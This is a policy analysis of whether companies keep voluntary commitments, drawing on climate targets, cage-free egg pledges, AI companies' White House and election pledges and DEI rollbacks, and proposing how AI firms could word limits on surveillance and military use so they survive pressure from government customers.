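Only three of the 88 admitted failures reached the press, and none of the 320 disappearances did. These counts put d, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, at roughly 3 percent for a company that reports its failure and close to zero for one that stays silent. In the first case of the model, the company loses 50 if it is exposed and 32 if it refuses the customer. With d at 3 percent, its expected loss from breaking the promise would be less than 2.

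The study found no significant reaction, on average, to missed targets in share prices, environmental ratings, the tone of media coverage or the number of shareholder proposals, even though investors and ratings firms can notice a failure without press coverage. Announcing a target, however, had improved a company's ratings and coverage.

The three companies whose failures made the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Around the time of the headlines, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 percent worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2 percent worse. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two companies are weak evidence that the coverage caused the losses, because share prices move for many reasons. If it did, the losses fell only on companies that had admitted failure.

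Companies with more news coverage of their emissions before 2020 kept their promises more often, but only by about six percentage points. The gap in how often promises silently disappeared was two points. These gaps may overstate the effect of press attention, since the press probably covers larger companies more, and larger companies have more money to spend on cutting emissions.

The cost of cutting emissions made a bigger difference. Companies in high-emission industries, where cuts tend to be harder, met their targets at a rate 14 percentage points lower than other companies. In the energy sector, only two companies admitted missing their targets, while 39 percent stopped reporting on them.

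Surprisingly, mandatory disclosure was associated with worse results. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it publicly. They also suggest that reported successes may be less reliable where disclosure is voluntary. The first explanation fits the model, in which a company looks for the least damaging way out.

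More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. This is only weak evidence against Downs and colleagues' argument that deep promises are harder to keep, because a percentage is a poor measure of depth. A power company that already plans to close its coal plants can promise a 40 percent cut and do nothing extra, while a 10 percent cut may be very hard for a cement maker. Companies also set these targets themselves, and those that chose large ones may have known they could reach them.

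### Why cage-free pledges did better

Food companies have a better record on eggs. Over the past decade, campaigners have persuaded supermarkets, restaurant chains and hotel groups to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens by a set date. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds many of these campaigns, wrote in about 2023 that almost 1,000 companies had followed through. That was 88 percent of those whose deadline had passed, compared with 61 percent for the climate targets.

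Cage-free pledges are exact, because a hen either lives in a cage or doesn't. Campaign groups know the deadlines and can restart their protests against a company that misses one. The pledges are also cheap to keep. In a hypothetical restaurant chain where eggs make up 2 percent of costs and cage-free eggs cost 15 percent more, keeping the promise raises total costs by 0.3 percent, which the company can work out before it signs. A steelmaker has no such simple way to keep a promise to cut its emissions.

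Bollard has an interest in the campaigns' success, and his figure leaves out pledges that were not yet due, which may include the harder ones. The pledges are also weak evidence of whether promises survive pressure from powerful customers, because the companies that made them were the customers. Egg farmers had to adapt to these companies, and no large buyer was insisting on eggs from caged hens.

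### AI promises to the White House

The eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had no numerical targets or deadlines. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies and agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent, but actual compliance may be higher or lower because the team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

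Inflection AI's score of zero for protecting its model weights may be too low. In January 2025 it told the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, that it encrypts the weights and lets only authorized staff with extra background checks handle them. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but if it is true, Inflection was keeping a promise it got no credit for. Silence about security is also the easiest kind to excuse, because a detailed account of a company's defenses would help thieves. The average score of 17 percent on model weights is therefore weak evidence that companies neglected to protect them.

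Scores could also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, but many made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although the paper notes that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The gap may reflect resources as much as sincerity, because the members include some of the largest AI companies, which have more staff to write and publish documents. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arranged to share non-public information with the government. This pattern fits the idea that companies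 mostly keep promises to do what they would have done anyway.

### After the White House changed hands

The Biden administration, which had asked for these commitments, left office in January 2025. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports what the 16 companies said when asked, after the election, whether they would keep their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce answered in general terms, without making specific commitments. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article quotes no answer from the other seven.

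Some companies said more when the Brennan Center asked for progress reports. Google listed its work under each of the eight commitments. Palantir wrote that it was proud to have signed, but pointed out that most of the commitments concerned developing large AI models, which is not its main business. Both replied on January 17, three days before the inauguration. Amazon (2025) replied eight days after the inauguration that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments".

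In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that co-founder Jack Clark said the removal was unintentional and that Anthropic still followed the commitments. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting its practices against newer agreements, such as a G7 code of conduct and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. The company says these frameworks overlap considerably. A company can therefore stop mentioning a promise but keep most of the practices behind it, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the promise has lapsed.

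None of this tested the commitments under pressure. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, but there is no public sign that his administration asked any company to drop its 2023 promises. When a government loses interest in a promise, companies have one less reason to keep it, but that is much weaker pressure than a threat to cancel contracts. The companies also had little to gain by withdrawing. Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that the promises were broad and not "game-changing commitments".

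### The AI Elections Accord

Twenty-seven technology companies signed an accord in Munich in February 2024 that made eight promises about deceptive AI content in elections. Among other things, they promised to detect it, label it and be open about their policies. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compares what the companies reported on three occasions.

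| Who asked | When | Share that responded |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Intelligence Committee | May 2024 | 85% |
| The accord's own website | September 2024 | Less than half |
| The Brennan Center | December 2024 | 44% (12 of 27) |

Fading interest after the US election in November could explain the low response in December, but not the low response in September, when the campaign was at its height. The more likely reason is that companies take more trouble to answer a senator who can call hearings than a website they run themselves. If so, their response depends on who is paying attention as well as how many people are.

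The review favored the companies by accepting their claims without checking them and combining each company's best ratings from the three rounds. Even so, it judged that companies had only partly met many of the commitments. The social media platform X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. The accord set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no way to audit the claims, so a company that had done very little could submit much the same letter as one that had done a lot.

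### Diversity programs at federal contractors

On January 21, 2025, President Trump signed an order against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, it required federal contractors to certify that they ran no DEI programs that violated anti-discrimination law. A false certification could be expensive because, as Blank Rome's *Living With The EO 14173 Certification Requirement For Federal Contractors* explains, the order invoked the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue companies that obtain federal money by deception.

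A second order, in March 2026, went further with a clause for most federal contracts that forbids contractors and their subcontractors to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government expects to collect compliance data from more than 6,000 contractors a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agencies Launch Contractor Inquiries to Enforce Anti-DEI Order* (2026). As with Secretary Hegseth's instruction on AI, the buyer wrote one demand into everybody's contract and did not have to negotiate with each supplier.

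This is only partly a test of customer pressure. A company could lawfully refuse the terms and give up its federal contracts. But the administration also claimed that many diversity programs were already illegal, which threatens companies with no government business too. Contractors had to guess which programs officials would object to, and a wrong guess could bring a lawsuit.

Several counts cover the months after the first order. Bloomberg Government's *‘Diversity’ Becomes ‘Belonging’ as Companies Shift DEI Lingo* (2025) and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges* examine the language of annual reports. Hotspots Magazine (2026) covers an index by the advocacy group Human Rights Campaign that rates companies' policies for LGBTQ employees. O’Rourke (2025) reports the research firm Revelio Labs' data on job advertisements.

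| What the count covers | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of "DEI" in annual reports from January 1 to March 12 | 396 (2024) | 180 (2025) | Bloomberg Government |
| Companies using "DEI" or similar terms in annual reports | 90% | 8%, two years later | Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance |
| Fortune 500 companies taking part in the index | 377 (2025) | 131 (2026) | Hotspots Magazine |
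| Advertised diversity jobs, compared with 2019 | 6% more (January 2025) | About 50% fewer (September 2025) | O’Rourke |

As far as anyone can tell, companies changed what they wrote and reported faster than what they did. The Human Rights Campaign found that companies had kept or expanded the policies its index measures, with no decline on any criterion. The conservative watchdog 1792 Exchange reviewed the 100 largest federal contractors. The Washington Times (2026) carried an article on the review, which argued that the contractors' changes "are more limited than they appear". The Human Rights Campaign wants to show that inclusion survives, while 1792 Exchange wants to show that the government should enforce its order harder. Their agreement on the facts despite these different motives makes the claim more believable.

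Delta Air Lines shows how a company's words and conduct can differ. Bloomberg Government named it among companies that had adopted new vocabulary such as "inclusion" and "belonging". Yet according to HR Dive, a study by Grumbach and Folsz lists it among companies that kept their diversity commitments.

The job advertisements measure conduct more directly, and most of their decline from the peak came before the order. There were about 10,000 in 2022, and the number was already back near its 2019 level when Trump took office in January 2025. It then fell sharply. Bloomberg Government's *ANALYSIS: Corporate Diversity Goals Vanish in Wake of Trump EO* also notes that many companies had cut back voluntarily in 2024.

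None of these counts compares contractors with other companies, so none can isolate the buyer's influence. The Human Rights Campaign observed that many of the companies that left its index hold federal contracts, but many that stayed probably do too. Parisi (2026) adds that total participation held steady at about 1,450 companies, so smaller firms must have roughly replaced the 246 Fortune 500 companies that left. This would fit with contractors leaving, because the biggest contractors are large companies. But large companies also attract more lawsuits and more attention from activists, and HR Brew (2025) mentions both as reasons for the retreat.

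A proper comparison would also have to allow for the earlier decline. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of contractors and 15 percent of other companies cut a program in 2024, and that 60 and 35 percent did so in 2025. The contractors' rate rose by 40 percentage points and the others' by 20. The difference of 20 points would be a fair estimate of what the buyer's demand added, as long as the two rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount.

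Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025) found that 78 percent of information technology companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, made notable changes to their diversity disclosures in 2025, compared with 31 percent of health care companies. The article suggests that health care companies faced continuing expectations from regulators and the people they deal with. This may be another case of companies' other relationships pushing against the government's demand, as doctors' opposition to executions did for drug makers, but the difference between industries is not clear evidence of it.

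Refusing may also have cost less than executives feared. Grumbach and Folsz compared companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, and found that those that kept their diversity commitments outperformed those that rolled them back. HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing* says the researchers tracked share prices and revenue. The result doesn't prove that refusing was safe for everyone, because financially healthy companies can resist more easily. Those with the most to lose from the government also probably gave in early, which would make the resisters look unharmed.

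### What the samples can say about customers

The cost of keeping a promise is the best-supported predictor of whether a company keeps it. Within one sample, results differed between high-emission and low-emission industries as cost would predict, and cost also helps explain why egg pledges did better than climate targets. The evidence that an exact promise with a deadline is more likely to be kept is weaker, because the egg pledges that had both were also the cheapest to keep. Public attention made a small difference to the climate targets, and the elections accord suggests that attention from someone with power over the company matters more.

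But these findings mostly concern promises that no customer had attacked, so they are weak evidence of how promises fare against powerful customers. Companies that miss climate targets have usually found the work too expensive or too low a priority, while a company under pressure from the Pentagon may be able to keep its promise at very little cost apart from the Pentagon's punishment for keeping it.

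A study of promises that customers had challenged would need a fairly large sample. If precisely worded promises survived these challenges 70 percent of the time and vague ones 40 percent, a researcher would need about 40 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Outside the diversity orders, the public record probably contains far fewer challenges than that.

Exact wording may also make a commitment more vulnerable when a buyer is hostile. Companies deleted their numerical goals for diversity in hiring and promotion, which officials were likely to treat as illegal, according to Bloomberg Government's analysis. In their annual reports they turned to softer terms such as "belonging", which set no enforceable standard. Google and OpenAI had similarly removed their most specific limits on military use first. The numbers and dates that help campaigners check whether a supermarket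 has kept its promise about eggs also make it easier for a hostile customer to identify what to ask a company to remove.

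## Writing AI commitments that can withstand a large customer

Exact wording helps hostile buyers as well as critics, so an AI company that wants a limit to last has to make the limit hard to withdraw and breaches easy to see. In the model, wording mainly affects d, the chance that outsiders notice a breach. The procedure for changing the text affects R, the cost of withdrawing the limit openly, and contracts and laws affect L, the legal cost of breaking it.

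### A weak draft and a strong one

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that a commitment specify both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. The table applies this advice to a promise about surveillance. Both drafts are invented, though the weak one uses phrases much like those in Google's contract with the Pentagon.

| Clause | Weak draft | Strong draft |
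|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | "Our models should not be used for inappropriate mass surveillance." | "No government agency, or contractor working for one, may use our models to search or combine the personal records of more than 1,000 US residents in order to find or follow individuals. This includes records the agency has bought." |
| Exceptions | "Suitable human oversight may make a use appropriate." | "The only exception is a search that a court has approved in advance." |
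| Relation to the law | "We comply with applicable law." | "The limit applies even where the law permits the use." |
| Who decides | Nothing | "A board committee whose members have no pay linked to sales decides whether a use is forbidden." |
| Contracts | Nothing | "We write this limit into every government contract and will not sign without it." |
| Changes | "We may update this policy as technology evolves." | "The committee must approve any change. We will publish the change and our reasons 180 days before it takes effect." |
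| Duration | Nothing | "The committee will review the limit by December 31, 2028. The limit stays in force unless we change it by the procedure above." |
| Checking | "We take compliance seriously." | "An outside auditor with a security clearance will report publicly each year on whether we kept the limit." |

Under the weak draft, the company could call almost any surveillance appropriate, and nobody could prove otherwise. Under the strong draft, a reporter with a leaked contract could check whether the company had kept its commitment by asking who the customer was, how many people's records the customer searched and whether a court had approved.

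The clause on the law matters because the customer may be able to change the rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, one of the policies that OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on. The customer can therefore loosen the limit without renegotiating the contract, unless OpenAI is right that the contract preserves today's standards.

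A review date is safer than an end date, because a company can get out of an expiring promise just by waiting. The White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and companies and critics could disagree about when that happened. The strong draft continues by default, so the company can end it only by acting and explaining why.

The strong draft has faults too. A tax agency that compares millions of returns with bank records to find evaders would violate it, though few people would call that mass surveillance. An agency could also split a large search into batches of 999 people to stay under the limit. To fix these faults, the company could exempt records that people submitted to the agency themselves and count all searches within a month together. Each addition would make the text fairer but give the customer's lawyers another phrase to interpret.

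### Making the text hard to change

A notice period gives employees, customers and legislators time to object before a change takes effect. In the earlier example, refusing the customer cost 32 and withdrawing the promise cost 20, so the company withdrew it. If six months of public argument raised the cost of withdrawal to 40, the company would keep the promise. Notice also makes a short ultimatum harder to satisfy. Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, and a company bound to wait 180 days could not have changed its policy in that time.

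But a company that only promises to give notice can break that promise along with its other commitments. Notice is more reliable when someone outside the company is entitled to it, as Delaware's attorney general is before OpenAI makes major changes to its governance. A long notice period can also help the company if public anger peaks at the announcement and fades before the change takes effect.

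Government purchasing rules already require one kind of notice. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, issued a standard clause for AI contracts in the fall of 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that suppliers must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails. The notice may not reach the public, and it does little good if the government requested the change.

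A company can require approval from people who don't answer to the sales department, so that the decision isn't left to those who see only the lost contract. The approvers' independence depends on who can replace them, and Anthropic's trust has the same weakness. Axon's ethics board could only advise, but its members embarrassed the company by resigning. A company could give its committee fixed terms and the right to publish a dissent, so that overruling it would attract attention without members having to resign.

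### Putting the limit in the contract

A customer can ignore a limit on a web page but has to ask the company to remove one from a signed contract. Online terms are particularly weak against the government. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the GSA clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking. The clause mainly protects government data, so a ban on surveillance may not conflict with it, but a supplier would be unwise to rely on its website alone.

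The contract can also specify what happens if the customer demands that the supplier remove the limit. The supplier could promise to keep the service running for six months while the customer moves to a competitor, much as Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch. This would partly answer the complaint that a supplier with limits can veto military operations. The supplier would lose M, the profit on the contract, but the customer would have less reason to treat the refusal as a threat.

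A company could go further and let its other customers cancel without penalty if it loosens the limit for anyone. Suppose 200 businesses each pay it $5 million a year. If 15 percent of them would leave, giving in would cost the company $150 million a year. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company could show these figures to the large customer, much as Schelling's house buyer could show the seller his bet. No AI company is known to offer such a right. The lost revenue would also be too small to outweigh punishments that cost billions, and customers that do business with the government might agree not to use the right.

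Publishing every request to remove a limit would make secret concessions harder. However, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. A rule to publish all such requests, announced before any dispute, would look less like an attack on a particular official, but it would still fail when a request is classified.

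A company that sets written limits doesn't necessarily lose every government customer. The Pentagon demands "any lawful use", but GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies get a 40 percent discount on usage-based prices and don't have to buy a minimum amount. A company with several government buyers can more easily withstand losing one, provided that buyer can't order the others to leave.

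### What a supplier can see and refuse

When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, it can check requests as they arrive, block some of them and suspend an account. A second, smaller model usually does the first check, and its mistakes matter more when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a customer sends a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. A filter that catches 95 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the others will stop 95 forbidden requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are errors. A military customer will press the supplier to loosen such a filter for ordinary operational reasons, without questioning the promise.

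A filter also checks only the text of a request, not the purpose behind it. A request to match names with addresses could be for a mailing or a surveillance program, and a customer can divide a forbidden task into steps that look harmless. Human reviewers with security clearances can look for patterns across requests, but only if the contract gives them access to the records.

When an AI model runs on a customer's classified network, the supplier usually can't see how it is used or refuse a request. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, and a drug maker is in much the same position once a wholesaler has its drug. The supplier can still ask for signed certificates of use, or require the customer to keep records that an inspector with security clearance can examine. It can also decline to provide the next version.

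Withholding new versions gives a company leverage when the customer has no good substitute. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. This dependence also alarms the customer. Toh and Mullins quote Emil Michael, who argued that private companies should not control the military's rules and policies.

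Training a model to refuse certain tasks is the only one of these limits that works inside a network the supplier can't reach. It also carries a legal risk, since the D.C. Circuit relied partly on Anthropic's training of Claude when it upheld the supply-chain designation. A supplier can reduce that risk by listing the refusals in the contract and letting the customer test them before installation. Under the court's reading, even a disclosed limit may count as manipulation, so a technical control that protects the promise can also increase P, the punishment for keeping it.

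### Promises that depend on competitors

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends conditional commitments for measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them. A company would promise to act if assured that all other leading developers will too, and would explain what assurance it would accept.

In the earlier example of joint refusals, a company refused only if it thought the chance that all the others would refuse was above 44 percent. A conditional promise removes that risk because it costs the company nothing until the others join. Once they do, the company loses 32 in profit but gains benefits worth 60, so it should sign even if it thinks success is unlikely.

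If two companies each promise to act once the other has acted, both can wait forever without breaking their word. They could avoid this by giving signed promises to a neutral body, which would publish them all on the day the last one arrived. But competitors that arrange a joint refusal to sell also risk an antitrust complaint.

If a commitment takes effect only when every company joins, any one company can veto it. By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreements to use models from xAI, Google and others on classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). A promise to refuse "any lawful use" terms only if every supplier refused them would never have taken effect. Requiring only suppliers with a combined market share of, say, 80 percent to join would be more realistic, though the remaining suppliers could then take the business.

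Assurance is also hard to get when contracts are secret. Google's terms became public only through a leak, so a competitor that relied on Google's word could not have checked it. For military limits, the companies would probably have to show their contracts to the same cleared auditor, with the government's permission, and even then they would still be tempted to defect.

### Auditors and public trackers

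Public trackers make it harder for companies to delete commitments unnoticed. AI Lab Watch keeps a page of AI companies' commitments, and The Midas Project noticed when Anthropic's White House commitments disappeared from its website. Trackers can compare published texts but can't see how a customer uses a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* suggests that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done and what they changed because of it. Reporting the changes would help distinguish promises that alter a company's behavior from descriptions of existing practice.

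Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability with three requirements: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. A tracker meets part of the first requirement. An auditor with access to contracts and usage records could meet it fully and ask for explanations, but would need a regulator, a court or the company's board to act on the findings.

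California has begun to build a market for such auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditing organizations, with criteria due by May 2027, and another that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to accept an audit. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend, by November 16, how to approach mandatory verification.

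Auditors face commercial pressure too if the company they audit chooses and pays them. When a commitment limits military use, the military also controls the auditor's security clearance and access. An inspector who works for Congress would depend less on the company and the military, but a company can't arrange that by itself.

### Laws that back up a published promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, turns some safety promises into legal duties. Developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

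These rules deter companies from breaking a framework but hardly deter them from rewriting it. A company under pressure can amend the text, publish a justification and comply with the new version. The maximum fine for one violation is only 0.5 percent of the Pentagon contract's $200 million. The main benefit is that the company must retreat in public, so outsiders can respond.

SB 53 gives almost no support to limits on military use or surveillance, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Legislators also weakened the bill's safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. The law did not cover the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

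New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's law. The federal government may overrule the states, since Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but signing gives them a recognized way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter must write a safety framework, follow it, send it to the European Commission's AI Office and record how and why they change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

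Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, enough to influence even a very large company. But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it also leaves out the uses the Pentagon fought over.

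Laws against deception cover a wider range of promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2014 Snapchat settled an FTC complaint that it had promised messages would disappear when recipients had simple ways to save them. Some customers left ChatGPT over the Pentagon agreement, which is some evidence that limits on military use affect consumers' choices.

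Statements about a company's ethics can count as advertising too. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a false advertising claim proceed over Nike's public defense of working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, before any trial on whether its statements were false.

Under deception law, a company that promises a limit, intends to keep it and later withdraws it openly has usually deceived nobody. One that secretly allows the forbidden use while still advertising the limit faces much greater legal risk. The law therefore raises L for a quiet breach and leaves R low. The law can also be awkward to enforce when the federal government is the customer, because the FTC's leaders owe their jobs to the president. State attorneys general and shareholders are more independent of the president. Anthropic filed for a public share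 offering in June 2026, and once its shares trade, investors could sue over false statements that affected the price.

### Federal rules on suppliers' limits

The federal rules in force in 2026 mostly disadvantage suppliers that set limits, and the bills that would protect those suppliers or restrict the Pentagon have not become law.

| Measure | Status | Effect on suppliers' limits |
|---|---|---|
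| Hegseth's instruction of January 9, 2026 | In force | Requires "any lawful use" in Pentagon AI contracts |
| National security memorandum of June 5 | In force | Provides for ending contracts with suppliers that limit government use |
| GSA clause | In force since October 19 | Overrides conflicting company policies and terms |
| Amendment against blacklisting | Rejected in a House committee in March | Would have protected some refusals from punishment |
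| Senate defense bill for 2027 | Approved in committee in June | Would restrict the Pentagon's own use of AI |
| House defense bill for 2027 | Passed by the House by mid-October | Would tell the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons |

The June memorandum could do the most damage to a supplier, but accounts of it differ. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use, either "for default or for convenience". CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the duty applies to companies that repeatedly impose limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a power to end contracts after a repeated pattern of conduct against administration policy. The type of termination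 matters because a supplier terminated for convenience is normally paid for the work it has done, while one terminated for default may owe the extra cost of a replacement and find later contracts harder to win.

GSA's clause shows that suppliers can sometimes negotiate better terms together. Its first draft gave the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After industry objected, the June draft limited the license to the purposes and scope of each contract. Companies objected through a public consultation, which carries far less antitrust risk than a joint refusal to sell.

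The rejected amendment, from Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. In the model's terms, it would have reduced P and left M unchanged, since agencies could still have bought elsewhere. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that the amendment failed 16–25 and that the committee's chairman, French Hill, worried about weakening government authority and argued that defense purchases will always include uses that somebody dislikes. That is a fair reason to let the government change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why a supplier should lose unrelated business over a refusal in one contract.

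The Senate bill would limit the customer instead. According to Liang, it would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, specify how people must be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would still allow lethal autonomous weapons, which Anthropic's limit did not. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang considers its domestic surveillance protections less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals.

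If Congress adopted such limits, "any lawful use" would exclude the forbidden uses for every supplier, and no company would have to lose a contract to defend the limits. But the House text leaves more to the Pentagon, and by October 15 only the House had passed its bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), so a company can't safely plan on the Senate's version becoming law.

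### Whether stronger promises could do harm

A promise that is hard to change may remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Amodei opposed using Claude in autonomous warfare because Claude was not reliable enough. If a later system made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, a permanent ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The company can reduce this risk by publishing what evidence would lead it to lift the ban, such as independent tests in which the system harms no more civilians than trained operators do. The customer will then press for easy tests, so the company should also specify who runs them.

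Emergencies are a harder problem for a 180-day notice period. The committee could be allowed to suspend a limit for 30 days if it publicly explained why, and any renewal would have to go through the full procedure. A government at war might call any request an emergency, but it would get only one month of access, and the public would know.

Strict consequences may also lead companies to promise less. Suppose a promise brings a company benefits worth 10 in trust and recruitment, and there is a one-in-five chance that a large customer will attack it. If the company would then lose 40 by being unable to withdraw, its expected loss is 8 and it makes the promise. If it would lose 60, its expected loss is 12 and it doesn't, so the public goes without a promise that had a four-in-five chance of going unchallenged.

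This objection is serious, because most of the mine companies refused to make even a promise with no legal consequences. Laws such as SB 53 answer part of it by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though a company can still fill the framework with weak promises. Fewer but firmer promises may also be more useful to people who rely on them. For example, an engineer deciding whether to join a company gains little from ten limits that its managers can remove at any time.

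AI Lab Watch suggests that companies distinguish their plans from binding commitments. A company could then explain what it expects to do in many situations and attach strict consequences only to the few limits it is prepared to lose a customer over. The distinction has to be clear from the start, which it was not in Anthropic's promise to pause.
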